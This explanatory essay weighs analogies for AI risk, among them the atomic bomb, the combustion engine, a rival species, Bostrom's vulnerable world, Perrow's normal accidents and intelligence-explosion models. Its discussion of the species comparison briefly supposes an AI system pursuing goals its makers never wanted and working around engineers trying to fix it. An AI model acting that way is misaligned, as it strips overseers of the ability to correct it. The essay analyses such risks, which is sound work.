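# Is AI like the atomic bomb, the combustion engine or a rival species?

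## What can a comparison between AI and an earlier technology show?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the science and technology of machines that process information in sophisticated ways, such as programs that translate languages, write software or steer cars. There is no long record of AI disasters, so people who argue about its dangers reason from things that do have a record. They often compare AI to two earlier technologies, the atomic bomb and the internal combustion engine. Another comparison is to a new species, more capable than humans, arriving on the same planet.

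The choice of comparison changes what people expect to go wrong. Someone who calls AI the new atomic bomb might expect governments to race each other for it until some state or terrorist group uses it. Someone who calls it the new combustion engine might expect it to spread into every trade and do a great deal of good, but leave behind damage that nobody chose and that takes decades to notice, rather than cause a single catastrophe. Someone who calls it a new species might fear that humans will end up where chimpanzees are now, with their survival depending on what a cleverer species happens to want.

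Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has said that the situation is "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to come and be our slaves. The essay *Against most AI risk analogies* lists this remark with others like it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, as a tool that people can and should stay in control of. They object to both utopians and doomsayers treating it as "akin to a separate species".

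### What AI systems do in late 2026

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models. A developer trains such a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text, then trains it further on particular tasks and on human judgments of its answers. Researchers have had to write harder tests as the models matched people on one task after another, including competition mathematics, according to Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*. By late 2026 the leading models had progressed from competition problems to research mathematics, and they often finished software jobs that take a skilled programmer a day or more. The US Census Bureau found about 17 per cent of American firms using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88 per cent a few months earlier.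 Baily and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the many big corporations in McKinsey's sample. Half of American workers had tried AI at work by the end of 2025, and 13 per cent used it daily.

Much of the argument depends on whether AI systems are tools or agents. A tool does one thing when someone uses it, while an agent chooses actions over many steps to bring about an outcome and changes course when circumstances change. For example, early AI coding assistants suggested the next line while the programmer typed. With a newer product such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the programmer hands over a whole job, and the system reads and changes files, runs the tests and looks for bugs. An agent in this sense need not have aims of its own, since it can spend all day on a goal that its user typed in.

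### How an argument from analogy works

Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews philosophers' work on what makes an analogy sound. In an argument from analogy, we use a familiar case, the source, to reason about a new case, the target. Because the two are alike in certain known ways, we infer that some further feature of the source plausibly belongs to the target too. The speakers at the hearing used the bomb, the engine and humans among the other apes as sources, with AI as the target each time.

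The known similarities make up the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy, terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes in 1921. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science writing in the 1960s, paid special attention to the neutral analogy, which consists of features of the source that the target may or may not share. Predictions come from these features. For example, an atomic bomb can destroy a city in a morning, and whether any AI system could do so is part of the neutral analogy until someone settles the question.

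Some resemblances weaken an argument from analogy, so counting them is not a reliable way to judge it, though John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant added a little probability. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today is frozen too, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. Judging by overall resemblance would therefore make life seem more likely on present-day Mars than on early Mars, even though cold makes life less likely.

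Bartha's test for an analogy has two parts. In the source (here, the earlier technology), the shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome that the argument carries over to the target (AI). Nothing known about the target may break that connection. In mathematics the connection is a proof, and in other fields a strong correlation is sometimes enough. When the outcome is a harm, people usually want evidence that the shared features caused it.

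In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it. The court reasoned that the maker could foresee that carelessness would hurt someone, and that the customer had no chance to inspect the contents first. Judges later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair work caused a lift to collapse. A lift is very different from ginger beer, but in both cases a careless firm had harmed an unsuspecting user. The cases fit the definition of analogy that the psychologist Gentner (2025) gives in *Analogy*, which is the same system of relations holding across different things, whether or not they look alike.

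The principle did not extend to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and already knew about its defects. The ginger-beer manufacturer had been responsible partly because the drinker had no such chance to find the defect. The analogy therefore failed, even though the crane, as a faulty product, superficially resembled the ginger beer more closely than the lift repair did.

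This rules out some quick objections to the AI comparisons and some quick endorsements of them. The difference between software and a bomb made of metal and uranium matters only if the metal or the uranium helps explain the outcome under discussion. For example, the difficulty of enriching uranium is one reason few states have the bomb. Likewise, the fact that AI and the bomb are both powerful and frightening doesn't show how AI would hurt people.

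Even a good analogy proves little by itself. It may make a conclusion more probable, or it may only show that the conclusion is worth investigating. Benjamin Franklin used an analogy in the second way in 1749, when he listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so perhaps it would also attract lightning. Franklin knew of no cause that linked this property to the other twelve, and he ended with "Let the experiment be made." Researchers can run some of the equivalent experiments on AI, for instance by watching what agents do when a task goes badly. Nobody can stage a war or an extinction as an experiment, which is a large part of why this debate relies on analogies more than laboratory research does.

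### General-purpose technologies and kinds of risk

A single past technology is a weak basis for comparison, because chance plays a large part in any one history. Many economists instead compare AI with general-purpose technologies, which spread across most of the economy, keep improving, and prompt further inventions. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out these three criteria in 1995. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, lists printing, steam engines, railways, electricity, motor vehicles and computers as examples. Nuclear weapons do not qualify, because almost nobody uses them.

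AI seems to qualify as a general-purpose technology. Besides the adoption figures, Baily and colleagues cite the products that other firms have built on language models, and the cost of training a model of a given size, which halved roughly every eight months through 2024. They call the evidence "suggestive". Calvino, Haerle and Liu had reached much the same view in a 2025 paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

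If AI is a general-purpose technology, it should resemble earlier ones in several ways. In Dafoe's account, early versions of such technologies often look harmless and not very useful, and the upheaval comes after several generations of improvement. The economy grows, but some groups and countries lose wealth or standing, and those who see this coming may resist. Civilian and military uses are hard to separate, which makes arms control harder. Dafoe does not think this category fully describes AI. He also compares the problem of controlling AI systems to the much older political problem of controlling armies and corporations, which societies have only partly solved.

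The vocabulary for harm comes mostly from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Misuse is harm that someone intends or causes by using the technology unethically, such as by faking a video to disrupt an election. An accident is harm from a failure that someone could have prevented, such as a collision after a self-driving car misreads the road. Analysts had been sorting AI risks into these two categories, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this missed a good deal because both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm.

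Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, in which a technology changes the situation people act in and many ordinary choices add up to harm that is no single party's fault. Their example is the European railway system of 1914, whose interlocking schedules forced armies to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to cause and widen the First World War, even though the trains ran as intended. Urban sprawl and climate change are structural harms from the combustion engine. A rough test is whether one person acting differently would have changed much. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such harms to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

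Real cases do not always fit into one category. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system, which would make the death a plain accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, at a time when the new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

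In all of these categories, any motives involved are human, which fits the bomb and the engine well enough. The species comparison concerns a system that pursues an outcome its makers never wanted. This could be called an accident, but that label leaves out the worry that the system might work around the engineers trying to fix it, which a car that misreads the road does not do.

### Fifty-five analogies, and what they do in policy

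People have compared AI to many things besides the bomb, the engine and a rival species. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in law and AI, gathered 55 analogies in *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review from the Institute for Law & AI, and grouped them by the aspect of AI that each describes.

| Group | Aspect of AI | Examples | What one of them brings to the fore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Alien, brain, black box | Alien: inhumanity, deception |
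| Operation | How AI works | Agent, evolutionary process, pattern-matcher | Agent: goals and incentives, power moving away from humans |
| Relation | How people stand towards AI | Tool, animal, successor to humanity | Tool: reliability and engineering |
| Function | How people use AI | Nuclear weapon, combustion engine, judge | Nuclear weapon: races between states, proliferation |
| Impact | Unintended effects | Pollutant, source of catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk: whether to halt progress |

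The bomb and engine comparisons belong to the same group, since both are accounts of what people use AI for. The species comparison is split among the alien, the agent and the successor, which belong to three other groups. So the speakers at the hearing may contradict each other less than they think. An AI system could work as an agent and still spread through the economy the way engines did. The comparisons conflict only where they lead to different predictions about the same harm.

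Other scholars classify metaphors differently. One scheme in Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research, orders them from tool to organism to human to mythical being, and the stakes tend to rise in that order. In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) derived 49 general frames from 685 metaphors in a linguistic database and checked them against 82 earlier studies. In Stone's example, talk of an AI "race" draws attention to speed and away from safety.

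Maas argues more broadly that the choice of metaphor shapes policy at five stages, beginning with invention. Soviet ideologists in the 1950s rejected the comparison between humans and machines, which by Maas's account turned Soviet research away from "thinking machines" for decades. Metaphors also influence which scholars study a technology and which of its effects regulators consider. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines gained support by emphasizing the injuries these weapons cause, an approach that has worked less well against "killer robots". Once an issue is on the agenda, the metaphor affects who seems suited to handle it. The American military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, which supported the creation of US Cyber Command.

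The last stage is legislation and the courts. In lawsuits over AI image generators, the plaintiffs call the programs collage tools that paste together stored copies of human work. The other side compares them to an art inspector who measures every picture without keeping any. *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that which comparison judges accept could affect whether they find infringement or fair use.

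These cases make the claim believable, but they don't show how strong the effect is. A military that wants a cyber command has good reason to talk about cyberspace, so the metaphor may just as easily have been a result of the policy as a cause of it.

Maas declines to rank the 55 comparisons. In his view a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That is fair when someone uses a comparison to explain AI or get an audience's attention, but too generous when they use it to predict. A comparison can fail, as it did for the lawyer who argued that the crane was like the ginger beer and lost the point. *Against most AI risk analogies* argues that people slide from explaining to predicting, until they treat a vivid picture as a credible model of AI that nobody has built. Anyone who wants to predict AI's harms from the bomb, the engine or a rival species first has to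 explain how that source caused harm, so that they know which causes to look for in AI.

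## Does each powerful technology do harm in its own way?

Perhaps neither the bomb nor the engine is a good guide to AI, because every powerful technology hurts people in its own way. If so, even an expert on factory accidents in 1900 would not have foreseen radioactive fallout, and an expert on fallout today may be just as badly prepared for AI.

Each powerful technology may have a typical mode of harm, which its own properties explain. This claim is specific enough to test, and more interesting than the trivial truth that guns and refrigerators do different damage. A mode of harm is the way a technology does damage, including who or what sets the damage off and how fast, concentrated, visible and reversible it is. The claim would be doubtful if very different technologies did harm in the same way, or if a single technology did harm in several unrelated ways.

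Seven questions make it possible to compare cases:

- What triggers the harm: an attack, a mistake, a breakdown or ordinary use?
- How long does the harm take to appear?
- How much can one event destroy?
- How many people are able to cause it?
- Is normal use harmful, even when nothing goes wrong?
- Can people see what is causing the damage?
- Can society learn from a first accident?

The last question matters because engineers have often made things safe by learning from failures. The technology writer Venkatesh Rao gives the example of pressure vessels in *The Titan Affair* (2023), an essay on the submersible that imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic. Engineers have built them for a very long time without fully understanding them, and they brought the accident rate down by gradual trial and error, which only works if the errors are small enough to survive.

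### Guns, chemicals and the ozone layer

Rao's essay ends by pointing out that most people think of nuclear weapons when they hear "weapons of mass destruction", but cheap small arms have killed far more people (reprinted in Bownds, 2023, *Managing the risks of AI in pragmatic ways*). Small arms are guns that one person can carry and fire, such as pistols and assault rifles. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, wrote in the *UNSG Millennium Report* (2000) that small arms kill more people in most years than the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs did.

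Boo and Hideg (2024) estimate in *Broken Ambitions* that about 580,000 people died violently in 2021, not counting suicides, and that firearms caused about 45 per cent of those deaths, or roughly 260,000. By comparison, the two atomic bombs killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Less than a quarter of the violent deaths in 2021 happened in armed conflict, and most of the rest were homicides.

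But a count of past deaths doesn't measure danger, because it excludes the deaths a future nuclear war could cause. Rao's comparison does show that a technology can kill huge numbers of people without any single catastrophe. Guns keep killing people even though everyone can see what they do. They are also cheap and last a long time. In parts of Africa in the mid-1990s, an assault rifle cost as much as a chicken or a bag of maize, according to Annan. Weapons looted in Libya in 2011 later turned up in Niger, Burkina Faso and Nigeria, as UN News reported in *From Libyan deserts to 3D-printed guns* (2026). A UN official told the Security Council in November 2025 that more than a billion firearms were in circulation, according to the United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, UN, Civil Society Leaders Sound Alarm*. Civilians hold about 80 per cent of small arms, Swissinfo reports.

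Rao expects AI to do damage in the same scattered way, through "millions of ordinary humans" whom AI tools have made overconfident. In both cases many people with cheap tools cause the harm, but Rao's overconfident programmer doesn't mean to hurt anyone, unlike most people who shoot someone.

Industrial chemistry is harder to describe, because related discoveries were used to feed people, blast tunnels and poison soldiers. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber found a practical way to make ammonia using nitrogen from the air. Ammonia is the basis of nitrogen fertiliser, which helps feed roughly half of humanity. It is also used to make explosives, and Haber's process kept the German army supplied with munitions during the First World War after a blockade cut off imported nitrate. Haber also directed the first large chlorine gas attack, at Ypres in 1915.

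Even fertiliser does harm in more than one way. Some of it washes off fields into rivers and the sea, where it feeds blooms of algae that leave the water short of oxygen. Certain fertilisers can also explode in bulk. At Oppau in Germany in 1921, workers were loosening a caked heap with dynamite, as they had done thousands of times before, when it blew up and killed more than 500 people.

Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) describes three other products of the same chemistry. Mustard gas attracted attention in 1913, when a flask of it broke in a Berlin laboratory and a chemist spent two months in hospital. Four years later it was used as a weapon on the Western Front. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for demolition and tunnelling, and within three years the Prussians were using it on French fortifications. Leaded petrol poisoned people through ordinary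 driving.

Changing Lanes describes mustard gas as an example of a technology with no use except destruction, which the world recognised and outlawed in 1925. The 1925 agreement banned using poison gas in war but not making it, and Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia a decade later. In the 1940s doctors developed one of the first cancer drugs from a close chemical relative of mustard gas.

Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that thinned the ozone layer, harmed people without any weapon or accident. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors researcher behind leaded petrol, helped to develop them in the late 1920s as refrigerator coolants, because the existing coolants could poison people or catch fire. In 1930 he breathed in some of the gas in front of chemists and blew out a candle with it, which showed that it was neither poisonous nor flammable.

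The demonstration was sound, but it tested for the wrong danger. Chlorofluorocarbons are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields life on the ground from much of that light. Nobody using a spray can could have noticed the damage. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the danger in 1974, and British scientists reported severe thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed to cut production, which was easier because few companies made the gases. The chlorine in the stratosphere will take decades to clear, and the Antarctic hole may not close until the 2060s.

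| Question | Small arms | Fertiliser | Mustard gas | Ozone-depleting gases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone fires | Farming, or an explosion in storage | A military order | Ordinary use and leaks |
| Delay | Seconds | Months for run-off, none for an explosion | Hours | Decades |
| Damage from one event | Usually a few lives | Slight for one field, hundreds of lives in an explosion | Thousands of casualties | Almost none |
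| Who can cause it | Anyone with a gun | Many farmers together, or one careless store | Mostly armies | Millions of users together |
| Harmful in normal use | Yes, as a weapon | Yes | Yes, as a weapon | Yes |
| Cause visible | Yes | Slowly for run-off, at once for an explosion | Yes | Only to scientists |
| Can society learn in time | Yes, but the killing continues | Yes | Yes | Partly, since the damage outlasts the ban |

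The columns differ a good deal, as we would expect if each technology did harm in its own way. But most of the questions had two answers for fertiliser, which fits less well with the idea that each technology has a single way of doing harm.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

None of these inventions came close to ending civilisation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, asks whether a future one might. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it can't put a ball back once it has drawn one.

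Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone abhors, and no one can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

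Bostrom describes four ways civilisation could be vulnerable, the first of which he calls "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that it required only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. If a million people could build such a bomb, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to use it in a given year, the chance of at least one explosion that year would be about 63 per cent. With a hundred million such people, we should expect about a hundred explosions a year. A more destructive weapon could threaten civilisation even if it were harder to make. Five semi-skilled people who need a year to make one small nuclear bomb might not threaten civilisation, but they would if they could make a germ that kills billions in the same time.

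In a "safe first strike" scenario, a few powerful actors can cause devastation and have strong incentives to do it, so the danger doesn't depend on anyone having unusual motives. By the mid-1960s each superpower could expect to have enough weapons left after a surprise attack to strike back, partly because submarines were so hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track, each side might have attacked for fear that the other was about to. The real atomic bomb is closest to this type, since few states have it and the danger depends on their reasons for using it.

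Climate change resembles what Bostrom calls "worse global warming", a structural risk in which a great many people each have a reason to do slight damage that adds up to the devastation of civilisation. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Ozone-depleting gases did harm in much the same way, on a smaller scale.

The remaining type, "surprising strangelets", is named after a hypothetical physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the planet into an exotic form of matter. People go ahead because they wrongly believe the technology is safe, so even perfect cooperation would not stop them. Manhattan Project scientists had a somewhat similar worry in 1942, when Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They correctly calculated that it would not, but if they had been wrong, the explosion would have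 killed everyone. American scientists did get a later calculation wrong. In 1954 they predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing.

Bostrom uses nuclear explosions to illustrate three of these four types. If bomb fuel were easier to produce, or submarines easier to find, the same physics would threaten people in a different way. How a technology does harm can therefore depend on quite particular facts, and its name is a poor guide to them. The urn metaphor is slightly misleading here, because a ball has its colour before anyone draws it, whereas an invention's danger depends partly on what else exists. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability can close when someone finds an affordable defence.

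### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied disasters that happen even though everyone is trying to prevent them. His theory of them began with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, traces the meltdown to four failures, any one of which the operators could easily have handled. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

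Perrow blames a combination of complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system there is little slack, so one failure leads to another before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can understand a failure even when they can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take over an absent teacher's class. Nuclear plants and many chemical plants are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow calls their accidents "normal" because they are bound to happen eventually, even if rarely.

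The obvious remedies for tight coupling and complexity conflict. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for discussion, but complexity requires giving authority to the operators on the spot, because only they are likely to work out what is going wrong.

Perrow's theory counts against the idea that each technology has its own way of doing harm. A reactor and a bank have almost nothing physical in common, yet both can collapse through a cascade of small failures. How people arrange a technology also matters. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft in separate, narrow lanes.

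A serious accident seldom becomes a catastrophe, because so much has to go wrong at once. A gas leak from a chemical plant at Bhopal in India killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people in 1984. The US government later counted 17 releases in America over 20 years that could have been as bad, but each time a condition for catastrophe was missing, such as the right wind or a crowd nearby. So a good safety record is weak evidence that a system is safe.

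The theory explains fewer famous disasters than one might expect. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) attributes the disasters at Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima to bad management and argues that complexity and coupling only made them worse. The company that ran Fukushima had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, evaded regulations and trained its workers poorly.

Perrow also concluded that people should abandon some of the most dangerous systems. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider this too pessimistic. They argue that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups and safety devices. They agree with him that these can backfire. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part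 of the core melted. But engineers can also use less hazardous materials, simplify the design or separate its parts. Dulac and colleagues seem right, though somebody then has to accept a less efficient plant.

### Is it the device or the people?

If bad management caused Fukushima, perhaps the harm always comes from users and institutions rather than from the device. Data on violence give this objection some support. According to Boo and Hideg, violence accounts for about 4 per cent of all deaths in Southern Africa and 0.07 per cent in Southern Europe, although guns work the same way in both places.

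In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner takes the objection seriously. "We all know that people have politics, not things," he writes, and he agrees that anyone who ignores the social forces behind a machine won't get far in understanding it. But taken literally, the objection implies that technical details don't matter at all.

Winner's best counterexample is a tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It picked a row in a single pass and saved five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973. By the late 1970s some 32,000 jobs had gone. Winner knew of nobody who thought this was a plot, and the farmers were using the machine exactly as its designers intended. There was no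 misuse to blame. (Scholars have disputed Winner's more famous example, in which the planner Robert Moses built low bridges on Long Island to keep out buses carrying poor and black New Yorkers. The harvester makes the point without it.)

Winner considers the atomic bomb an extreme case because any state that owns one, democratic or not, has to keep it under a rigid chain of command. Most technologies leave people more choice. Institutions strongly affect how much harm a technology does, but they can't change what kinds of harm it can do. Good policing can prevent many shootings, but a pistol can't destroy a city however bad the policing is. No law can make chlorine harmless to ozone, so governments had to keep it out of the air.

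Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs in several lawsuits over AI, applies Winner's argument to AI in *Extinction-level capitalism*. Butterick expects that AI, even when it works as intended and nobody uses it maliciously, will concentrate wealth until people who no longer matter to the economy stop mattering in politics too. This prediction depends on AI replacing workers on a large scale, and Butterick's evidence for that comes largely from AI executives' own predictions and from what investors are paying for.

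### When a technology has many uses

Unlike a tomato harvester, which has one job, electricity has thousands of uses and does harm in many ways. It kills people by shock and by starting fires, and a power cut can kill a patient who depends on a machine. Coal-fired power stations have killed many more through air pollution. These harms have different triggers and delays, and some are much easier to trace than others. Any description that covers them all is likely to be too vague to predict anything. AI also seems to be a general-purpose technology, so the claim that each powerful technology does harm in its own way may fail for the technologies most like AI.

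Writers on AI have compared it to things that do harm in different ways. The Roots of Progress' *Four lenses on AI risks* treats AI as buggy software, as a complex system that can collapse without much warning, as an agent whose interests differ from its employer's, and as a more advanced culture or species. Changing Lanes suggests that one AI system might be like mustard gas and another like dynamite or leaded petrol. A system that designs biological weapons would be like mustard gas. The program that Amazon tried out for screening job applicants, which learned to mark women down from ten years of mostly men's résumés, is more like leaded petrol.

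It might be better, then, to ask the seven questions about particular uses of AI. There's little reason to expect the same answers for a program that screens résumés and one that helps to design a pathogen. Asking about each use separately would produce more definite predictions, but would mean giving up the idea that AI as such has its own way of doing harm.

A technology could still do harm in its own way if all its uses shared some harmful feature. Combustion engines give off exhaust whether they drive an ambulance or a tank, and when an electricity grid fails, everything on it without backup power stops. Someone who studied only ambulances, or only hospital equipment, could easily miss how much damage these features do in total. To find AI's own way of doing harm, researchers would need to identify such a feature, common to uses as different as translation software and weapons, and explain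 how it leads to damage.

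## Is AI like the atomic bomb?

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. It has essentially one use, unlike electricity or AI, so the harm it does is fairly easy to describe. People who compare AI with the bomb are usually thinking of a particular feature, such as how many people it could kill, the runaway reaction inside it or the rare metals it requires. AI could share one of these features and lack the others.

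### Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the false alarms

The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. American officials in the 1940s estimated that about 70,000 people had died in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki. In the 1970s a mostly Japanese group of researchers estimated about 140,000 and 70,000 deaths by the end of 1945. The estimates differ so much partly because nobody knows how many soldiers and Korean labourers were in the two cities. Blast and fire killed most of the victims, and radiation killed others over the following weeks. Survivors had higher rates of leukaemia and other cancers for decades.

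The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,240 nuclear warheads in January 2025, down from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Nine states own them, and Russia and the United States have nearly 90 per cent. About 2,100 were on missiles that could launch at short notice. A common type of American submarine warhead is about six times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but Chatham House, a research institute in London, counted 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when nuclear weapons were nearly used. Several were false alarms. In 1979 American air-defence computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training scenario. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided to report a malfunction. In 1995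 Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. Historians disagree about how close any of these incidents came to a launch.

The atomic bomb does concentrated harm. A handful of leaders can set it off, on purpose or by mistake, and it can destroy a city in seconds. Everyone can see what caused the damage. AI has not hurt people like this so far, so the comparison is mostly about what future systems could do.

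### How a chain reaction grows or dies out

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases energy and two or three neutrons. Some of the neutrons escape from the metal, and others split more nuclei. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The chain reaction grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

Suppose the factor is 2. One split causes two, then four, then eight, and each generation takes about ten billionths of a second. After 80 generations, in less than a millionth of a second, about 2.4 trillion trillion nuclei have split. That is nearly a kilogram of uranium, enough to release about as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. Almost all of the energy comes from the last ten generations, because less than a gram has split after the first 70.

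If the factor is 0.9, a thousand splits cause 900 more, then 810, and the reaction dies out by the eightieth generation, after only about 9,000 additional splits. The same metal can behave either way depending on its size and shape, because a larger share of the neutrons escapes from a small lump. A bare sphere of uranium-235, the form of uranium used in bombs, must weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a reaction.

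A factor only just above 1 can be manageable. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942, they let the factor reach about 1.0006, and the power doubled only every two minutes or so because a small share of the neutrons emerge seconds late. The team had measured the reaction as they stacked up the uranium and graphite, so they knew in advance roughly which layer would take the factor past 1.

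### When AI speeds up AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Whether this would happen depends on which of two opposing effects is stronger. Better AI does more research, but each further improvement takes more work because researchers find the easy ones first.

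*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a simple example. One AI system does all the work of AI research on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two systems. The next doubling takes more papers, but there are now two systems to write them.

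| Doubling | AI systems at work | If progress slows: papers needed | Months taken | If progress accelerates: papers needed | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If each doubling of the software's efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, progress slows, because the workforce only doubles each time. If each doubling takes one and a half times as many, progress speeds up, and in theory the software would become infinitely efficient after eight months, though physical limits would prevent this. Progress stays at a constant pace if the number of papers exactly doubles each time.

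Eth and Davidson express the balance as a number, r, which is how many times the software doubles whenever the total research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. This resembles the multiplication factor in a chain reaction, except that a chain reaction below 1 stops almost at once, while AI research below 1 would continue. Even such a "fizzle" could be very disruptive. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35 per cent longer than the one before, but the software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year.

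In March 2025 Eth and Davidson thought r was probably above 1, because software had been improving faster than the research effort behind it had been growing. They were considering a future where AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, used data on how much AI was already helping. They measured capability with an index that combines many tests, and calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain was 9 per cent, which is below that threshold, though they think the gain has been rising.

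Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that AI progress will become self-sustaining only if AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improved, the tasks AI still couldn't do would hold research back, and if only the range of tasks grew, a fixed stock of chips would be spread too thinly across them. Tadepalli's estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, where anything above 1 is enough. But the efficiency figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52, and progress became self-sustaining in 49 per cent of simulations. The model also leaves out the chips needed to run experiments and train new systems, which could slow progress further.

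AI has also become better at choosing experiments, which might strengthen the feedback. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems of the kind that AI companies work on. The models and experts designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran every experiment on a single chip for up to 40 hours. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

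The models' final scores improved much more steadily, doubling about every 15 months. The models also relied on adjusting and combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' submissions and found no real inventions, although the human experts didn't invent anything either. When they hid how the score worked in four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. Real research is often like that, because researchers aren't given a reliable measure of success.

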